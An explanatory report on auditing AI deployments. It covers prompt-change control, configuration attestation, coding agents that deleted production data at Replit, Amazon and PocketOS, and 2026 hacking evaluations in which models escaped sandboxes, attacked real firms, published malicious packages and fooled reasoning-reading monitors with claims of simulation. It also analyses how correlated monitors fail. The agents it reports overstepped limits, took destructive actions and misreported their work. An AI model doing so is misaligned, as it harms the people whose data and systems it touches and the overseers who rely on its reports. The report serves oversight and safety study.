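Musk also blamed the model. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the behaviour with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). This is compatible with xAI's account, because the same three lines might have made a different model merely rude. If so, testing the weights with a wide range of prompts could have revealed the weakness, but not that xAI was about to trigger it.

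xAI had promised to publish its prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history (Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to make each deployment update the public copy automatically. By comparison, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their most advanced systems at the time, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

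### What an auditor could check

An auditor could start by listing every person and system that can change the text that reaches the model. At xAI, a list of only the people with permission to edit the prompt file would have covered the May incident but not the July one, in which a code update supplied the text. To test whether changes can skip review, the auditor could also ask an engineer to try pushing an unapproved change through a copy of the release system, ideally when no reviewer is working.

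*Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) recommends that companies document each prompt version, the reason for the change, the deployment settings and the people who approved it. An auditor should compare this release record with requests captured from the live system, because the finished prompt may contain text from several places. This comparison would have exposed the old instructions in Grok on the first day.

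*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes that providers disclose any change to components such as system prompts, classifiers, routing, tool access or the amount of computing allowed per answer. This list would have covered Anthropic's length limit, its effort setting and the 2025 load-balancing change. It doesn't include the way a harness trims old conversation, which is where the caching fault was, so an auditor would do better to require a record of any change to what the model receives or to how the system handles its output.

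A prompt's wording is poor evidence of what a model will do with it. Neumann and colleagues warn that an approach based on wording could end in "certification of intent rather than performance". Each change therefore needs tests, and Anthropic has now promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. An auditor could check that each release has test results dated before it.

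*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple statistic for such tests. The company keeps a fixed set of requests and runs them through the old version, t, and the new one, t+1. If g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person, then the behavioural drift is

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Suppose the online shop with the refund agent edits its prompt and then replays 1,000 old conversations. In 14 of them, the agent now pays where it used to ask for approval, so D is 0.014. Someone should read those 14 conversations. A nonzero D is not in itself a failure, because a change may be an improvement.

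*RADE* acknowledges that the statistic cannot detect a change in content if the type of outcome stays the same. Grok replied to posts both before and after July 7, so D could have been close to zero while the replies turned antisemitic. Companies also need to score the content.

Releasing a change to a small share of users first limits the damage a bad change can do, provided someone compares those users with the rest. The misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests was in effect an accidental staged release. The fault affected less than 1% of requests for 24 days, and Anthropic did not identify it until after that share had jumped. An auditor should ask what measurements would lead the developer to stop a rollout, and whether it has ever stopped one because of them.

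Auditors can also measure separately how long a company takes to notice a problem, find its cause and undo the change. Anthropic's three changes in 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, but engineers reversed the length limit immediately once they had the 3% result. Nearly all of the delay came from noticing the problem and finding its cause. xAI didn't notice its problem until the morning, and took hours more to stop the chatbot. A company could rehearse the last step by restoring the previous day's prompt and settings across the whole service while an auditor times it.

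### If the review steps were followed, what is an audit worth?

The caching fault shows a limit of certifying procedures. Anthropic's engineers followed its review and testing procedures, but the bug still shipped. An auditor who visited on March 26 would have found nothing wrong.

That auditor could still have noticed some gaps without knowing about the bug. Many Anthropic staff used a different build from customers, and the automated reviewer could not see all the code repositories relevant to the change. Anthropic has since promised to fix both. It is doubtful that these fixes would have caught the bug in March. The display change hid the bug even in public builds. When Anthropic later gave its reviewer the missing code, Opus 4.6 still missed the bug, while Opus 4.7, which was released three weeks after the bug shipped, found it.

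So an audit would probably not have prevented this fault. It might have shortened it, for example by requiring a test of long idle sessions on the public build or a quicker way to link complaints to recent releases. The case for auditing is much stronger at xAI, where one person could change a public chatbot's instructions and a similar change had already been made in February. A certificate for change management could reasonably guarantee that someone with authority approved each change, that the company tested it, and that the company can reverse it within a stated time, but not that the change is a good one.

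Thorough testing also delays each change. Anthropic now plans "soak periods" for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, meaning the change runs for a while before wider release. An urgent safety fix can't be delayed that long, so developers need a faster route. An auditor should look most closely at who uses that route and who reviews those changes afterwards.

### Tying a certificate to the running configuration

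Even if a company's change process is perfect, outsiders must still take its word for what is running today. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI providers and found that none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the system answering requests was the one in the safety evaluation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports the same result for 13 model developers and hosting companies. A model's name may also stay the same when the model changes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

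A certifier could record a hash of the approved configuration. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the string. The hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment this way and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who noted the hash can return to the same version later.

A useful hash would have to cover the rest of the configuration as well as the model file. In 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same frozen model file, in a statement that Willison reproduced. A hash of that file would have confirmed this. But a hash of the model file would also have matched throughout the token-selection fault of 2025, because the error was in the code that used the weights. A hash of the full configuration would change with every release, so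 the certifier would need a rule for which changes require new tests.

Another weakness of a hash is that the company reports it, so a provider could publish the certified hash and run something else, by mistake or on purpose. Attested hardware addresses this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a type of chip that contains secret numbers from the factory and uses them to sign statements about its own software. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The chip signs the list of hashes and a fresh number supplied by the outside party, so the provider cannot replay an old report. The outside party compares the hashes with the expected values and sends data only if all match.

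The hashes are only useful if the outsider knows which software they correspond to. Ideally, the software has a "reproducible build", so anyone can compile the published source code and get an identical file. Remote log-ins are also a problem, because an administrator could use them to alter the system after the chip has signed the hashes.

Trask and colleagues used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that Google could not see. The pilot had several limitations. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the outside evaluators could not inspect all of it. They also could not rebuild the operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the report. The method normally protects users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. The pilot used a single Nvidia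 H100 processor, whereas the largest models need many machines.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) argues that the guarantees of attestation must be "understood narrowly", and Anthropic's faults show why. In April 2026, attestation would have confirmed that the API was running the right software, even while Claude Code kept sending it instructions to discard reasoning. In August 2025, an auditor who verified the correct group of Sonnet 4 servers would have learned nothing about the requests going to other servers.

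Provable inference would, in principle, go further. The provider would attach to each answer a mathematical proof that it came from particular weights, a particular input and an agreed procedure for choosing tokens. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware. The method is impractical for everyday use at present because, for large models, producing the proofs takes far more computing than producing the answers. It could have exposed the token-selection fault if the proof had referred to the intended calculation rather than the faulty compiled code.

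This kind of proof covers the calculation, so its value depends on whether the certificate also specifies the prompt. Otherwise, a valid proof in May 2025 would have confirmed only that Grok's replies about South Africa were computed correctly from its weights and the employee's new instructions.

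## Coding agents with access to live systems: Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

A bad edit to a prompt can make an AI system misbehave, but a coding agent with access to a live system can do serious damage even when its instructions are sensible. Software companies usually keep at least two copies of their software. Programmers test changes in a development or staging environment, while customers use the production environment. In the three cases below, a coding agent asked to build or repair software deleted something in production.

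### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for the business-software industry, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. SaaStr says he gave the agent eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

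The agent kept making changes. After some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands and erased the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reported. SaaStr describes the agent's answer as deception but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so the answer may have been a guess.

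The agent needed no special credential, because the app had one database for development and live use. "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database," SaaStr wrote, accepting some of the blame. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. He announced separate databases, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code.

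Testing the model could have shown that it sometimes ignores a freeze, but not that Lemkin's experiments were running on live data. Anyone could have discovered this in minutes by adding a made-up contact during development and checking whether it appeared in the live app.

### Amazon, December 2025

Amazon makes a coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The report's four unnamed sources said that engineers let Kiro resolve an issue without intervening, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (quoted in The Decoder).

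Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. According to the excerpt in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, these engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require.

Amazon rejected the newspaper's account of the cause. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customers inquired about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon first told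 the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon never released its internal review, so outsiders don't know what the engineer asked Kiro to do. They also don't know whether Kiro requested permission for the deletion and someone approved it, or someone had changed the default so that Kiro didn't ask.

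In either version of events, testing Kiro's model would not have revealed what the engineer's role allowed. An auditor could have listed what the role permitted, compared that with what the job required, and tried a deletion in a dummy environment to see whether a second person had to approve it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, and it stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described what happened on Friday, April 24. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment and had not been asked to delete anything. During the task, it found that a credential did not match.

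The agent looked for an API token, which a program uses like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single command deleting the volume, the unit of storage that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but Railway confirmed the command and the source of the token.

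On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The missing data was back by Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

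Crane blamed Cursor for marketing protections that did not work and Railway for an interface that deleted production data without confirmation. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, but acknowledged that the agent had reached an old endpoint that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. A volume deleted in Railway's dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours, while deletion through the API was immediate. A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applies to both.

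### The token that would have saved the database

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access that its task requires. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes account tokens, which can do anything their owner can do across all projects, and project tokens, which work in one environment of one project. PocketOS's token was an account token. If the only token the agent could reach had been a project token for staging, Railway would have answered the command with "Not Authorized", and the production database would have survived.

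Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". According to the documentation, tokens can be limited by environment, but Crane has a point about operations. A customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token in the Railway forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The accepted answer was that none exists, and that dimau could instead instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive.

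This gap matters because PocketOS probably needed its domain token in production. A project token for production would have protected other projects, but the agent might still have been able to use it to delete this database. The safe arrangement would have been to keep only the staging token on the machine where the agent worked and the domain token elsewhere.

An auditor could test for this by searching a developer's machine for credentials, as the agent did, and trying each one on a decoy volume in production. Testing Claude Opus 4.6 alone could not have found a token in a PocketOS file, but it had revealed the tendency to use one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one example, an agent hits an authentication error and searches files for other tokens. Anthropic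 had documented the general pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on tests of that model. PocketOS could therefore have known that its agent might misuse a stray credential, but it didn't know that it had left a dangerous one where the agent could find it.

### Inherited access and written rules

Nobody seems to have worked out what access the agent needed in any of the three cases. Kiro had the engineer's permissions, Cursor's agent could read whatever was on the developer's machine, and Replit's agent worked directly on the app's only database. PocketOS kept staging and production separate, but its account token worked in both.

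Backups offer little protection if the key that deletes the data can also delete the backups. Railway's database documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept backups that its customer couldn't see. Abdelwahab says that the company stores separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. At Replit, the rollback had worked all along, but the agent's false answer nearly stopped Lemkin from trying it. Both companies would have learned more from having staff rehearse restoring the data without using the main key or asking the agent for advice.

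Lemkin and Crane both relied on written instructions, which cannot block a command, just as the online shop's prompt could not block a refund. Instructions can also fail to cover the relevant case. After the deletion, Cursor's agent quoted a rule that prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. That rule didn't mention databases, although another rule prohibited guessing.

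Replit now prevents its agent from modifying the production database, a limit that Lemkin could only ask the agent to follow. The agent reads production data through a read-only copy. It can still change production indirectly, because if it deletes a table in the development database, publishing the app carries that deletion into production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so the last safeguard depends on the user heeding the warning.

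### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic has measured how people respond to such warnings in Claude Code, which by default used to ask users before running commands or editing files. On March 24, 2026, the company introduced auto mode, in which an automated classifier makes these decisions instead (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Users were accepting 93% of permission prompts at about that time. By August they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

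A high acceptance rate for permission prompts proves little on its own, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

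The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product, so the gap may be smaller in real work. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions collected from Anthropic employees' sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

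Many users bypass some or all of the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start with permission checks bypassed, and 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. An auditor who checks only that the approval feature exists would miss this, so auditors should also check the settings on developers' machines.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked bigger questions less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger.

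If two reviewers in Amazon's new peer review each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). A colleague who reviews one production change a day should do much better than a tester on the fiftieth prompt, but Amazon would have to measure that. It could use Anthropic's method of slipping harmless requests that look dangerous into the review queue and counting the refusals.

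### Is "user error" a fair description?

Amazon's description is defensible because the engineer's role allowed the deletion, and a faulty script or a tired person with the same role could have done the same thing. Correcting the role protects the service whichever tool the engineer uses next. A company also controls permissions directly but can only influence what a model does. The Daily WTF makes a similar case against PocketOS, arguing that Cursor's dangers were well known and that teams like Crane's switch protections off. Crane's post doesn't describe Cursor's approval settings, so it is unclear whether PocketOS had switched any off.

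But permissions explain only why a deletion succeeded, not why it was attempted. According to the Financial Times's sources, the engineers wanted an issue resolved and Kiro chose to delete the environment. At PocketOS, even Abdelwahab, whose employer had good reason to emphasise the token, wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that the agent had decided to. The term "user error" also leaves unclear who made the mistake. If the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, it may have been whoever set up the role. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in how the incident is explained.

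Amazon's point that any tool could have caused the outage also leaves out how often each tool would. The expected number of accidents is roughly

N × p × q

where N is the number of actions taken, p is the chance that an action is destructive, and q is the chance that the permissions let a destructive action through. Suppose an agent is exactly as careful as an engineer but takes twenty times as many actions. The same badly configured role will then cause twenty times as many accidents. "Misconfigured access" is a fair description of one cause of the AWS outage, but on the reported facts "not AI" is wrong.

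For a certifier, q is the easiest of the three to check, because an attempted deletion either goes through or fails. It is harder to decide whose permissions to examine. Crane says Cooper's first response to the PocketOS deletion included the words "We have evals for this." Railway continuously tests its own AI assistant, which holds destructive changes for a person to review, but Cursor's agent called the API directly. An audit of Railway could have found the missing delay and an audit of PocketOS could have found the token, but an audit confined to Cursor would have found neither.

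## Security tests that reached real companies in 2026

AI developers test how well a model can hack before releasing it, so they know which safeguards it needs. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a made-up scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. Testers switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking, because these would hide what the model can do. The sandbox is then the main protection for everyone else's computers.

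In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that models being tested had acted against real companies or people. Anthropic explained the same events three times in six weeks, and its explanation changed.

### Three accounts of the same events

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It went through 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30. All three involved test environments built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

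In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that company instead. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in under an hour, before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

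The July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that these systems were part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, but said that how far Mythos 5 had gone fell short of ideal behaviour.

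On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems alongside the operational failure. One was motivated reasoning, meaning the models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness. The company also admitted it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and reported a fourth incident. It said that what Claude had written was not enough to justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

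### How the first search missed an incident

The fourth incident was discovered because Anthropic had arranged for METR to investigate the others. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. For that search, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records (an "agentic search") so that it could disclose the incidents quickly.

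In one of those runs, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

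Finding all four again is only limited evidence that the scan catches other such incidents. A scan that caught only half of them would still find four out of four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan. The July mistake was also in which transcripts Anthropic searched, not how well it read them. An auditor could check for this kind of gap by comparing the runs searched against a separate record of all runs, such as computing bills.

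On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

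### Evidence for the new reading

During its run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements to reflect what the model believed, and its researchers tested that interpretation for the September assessment.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 assessed each tool result from the run in isolation and judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence as real only three times, for about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system when it had no task to finish.

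The researchers also cut the transcript off at a chosen step, changed what the model saw, let it continue many times, and had another model grade the results. In one case, they added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief that the target wasn't real had been driving the attack, correcting it should have made more difference.

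When a line of output made it explicit that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every rerun, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

The reruns also undermined July's most hopeful finding. When researchers replayed the point at which the internal research model had stopped its attack, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so Anthropic may have been lucky in the original run. But when researchers gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

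Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and evidence that the company was long established barely changed that rate. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. Anthropic's original prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag.

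These experiments have weaknesses. Language models graded most of the results, and each rerun starts from a transcript that may already contain bad behaviour, which could encourage more of it. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal workings for signs that it doubted its own statements, and found only weak evidence of this.

### Could tests of the model have given a warning?

To see how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

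Anthropic warns against taking these rates literally. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work produces an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

The results don't show steady progress, either. Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%, both lower than the rates for the two newest models. Mythos 5 was the outlier, and Anthropic thinks this was partly due to a training decision it now calls a mistake. It had left out some early exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, such as rewarding the model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic's safety evaluations at the time showed a small decline, within the usual variation between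 training runs.

So tests of the model could have revealed the tendency, but the ones Anthropic ran before release did not. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Liu's proof describes this gap, in which real use puts a model in situations that its evaluator never produces. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its standard tests.

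No test of the model could have revealed the open connection, but someone could have found it by trying to reach an outside address from inside Irregular's environment. As in the AWS outage, access and conduct both mattered, because the open connection let harmful actions through and the models attempted them. The July account concentrated on the connection, and the September revision also covers the models' conduct. The revision is more credible because it was unflattering to Anthropic's own product, and the company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check it.

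The four incidents still lack independent confirmation. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks but does not appear to have published findings on them as of early December 2026. Its October 20 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers a different subject and draws only on the company's August risk report.

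### Which safeguards would have caught the attacks

Anthropic ran several of its safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents, with these results:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers used on released models | Would block | Would block | Would block |
| Claude Code's auto mode classifier | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 7% | Denies 55% |
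| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flags about 1% of actions; probably misses the incident | Flags the incident | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |

A certifier couldn't count the hacking classifiers as protection for tests of this kind, despite their seemingly perfect results. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe a hacking exercise, and would have stopped the test before it measured anything. Auto mode did badly on the research model, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise and Anthropic had told the classifier not to block those.

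Anthropic also reports that the real-time monitors it built after July catch these behaviours reliably. This is weaker evidence, because the monitors' builders already knew which behaviours to look for.

The offline monitor missed the most serious incident because it read the model's written reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. But the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. The actions alone did not raise a flag. A company would therefore benefit from running one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't.

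### Why two miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

A company with two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks might tell a certifier that both will miss the same attack only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). This is true only if the monitors' errors are independent. If both monitors read the model's reasoning, the same false explanation could mislead both.

In an invented example, 8% of attacks come with a persuasive claim that the target is simulated. Each monitor misses 90% of those and 3% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

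0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.03 ≈ 0.10

as the company said. Assume that within each group of attacks the two monitors' errors are independent. Both then miss

0.08 × 0.90² + 0.92 × 0.03² ≈ 0.066

of all attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 66 get past both monitors, compared with the 10 that the company promised. A third monitor of the same kind would only reduce this to about 58.

In general, if the monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

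P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In the example, ρ is about 0.62. The company could catch more attacks by replacing the second monitor with a much cruder one that sees only actions and misses half of all attacks, whatever the model writes. About 5% of attacks (0.10 × 0.5) would then get past both monitors, fewer than get past the original two.

An auditor should therefore ask how many attacks no monitor caught when the company ran all its monitors on the same set. That set should include attacks with convincing false justifications. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and found similar behaviour in models from other developers.

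### OpenAI's monitors were not running

In July 2026, models escaped their isolated environment during OpenAI's internal hacking evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model working under reduced safeguards.

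Irregular's environment had an open connection, but OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox. The models got out of the sandbox through previously unknown flaws, so a simple connection test before the run would probably have found nothing wrong.

Monitoring could have provided a second layer of protection. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not extended this to the evaluations in question. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. If an auditor had asked whether OpenAI had such monitors, the answer would have been yes. The auditor would have learned more by asking for a list of every place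 where models run and the monitors that cover each one.

In an evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards, using ChatGPT's ordinary harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That reduction is much larger than the harness effects in the experiments described earlier, although the tests measured different things.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs. In late May, one team noticed unauthorised communication between agents and some forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 and later made repairs and resumed the evaluations. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

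OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must be told about an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An auditor could test this by triggering a realistic alert at night and timing the response.

METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, analysed the incident at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The signs in May and June were outside that scope.

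### The UK test had internet access by design

UK AISI's testers deliberately connected their test environment to the internet so that models could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. They also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

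Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to push for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

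The behaviour began on July 25. On July 28, general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI had no real-time monitor built for this evaluation.

UK AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An auditor who only compared the environment with its specification would have missed this, because the internet connection was intended. An audit should also check when someone last reviewed each accepted risk and which models they considered. UK AISI will now require a justification each time it grants internet access.

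Flawed prompts also contributed to the behaviour in some runs by leading the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. They don't fully explain it, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate alignment investigations on October 23. Järviniemi and colleagues, working for UK AISI, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model has written that it is in a simulation. On that view, Anthropic's 82% figure deserves more weight than its caveats suggest, at least as a sign of what Mythos 5 is willing to do.

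Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in UK AISI's hacking tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A certifier could hold test environments to that requirement, because a test's safety would then not depend on the model being tested.

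### New requirements for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the July incidents. It has resumed them under a set of practices that it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. Its August post lists them:

- **Isolation:** Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers verify this setup before every evaluation.
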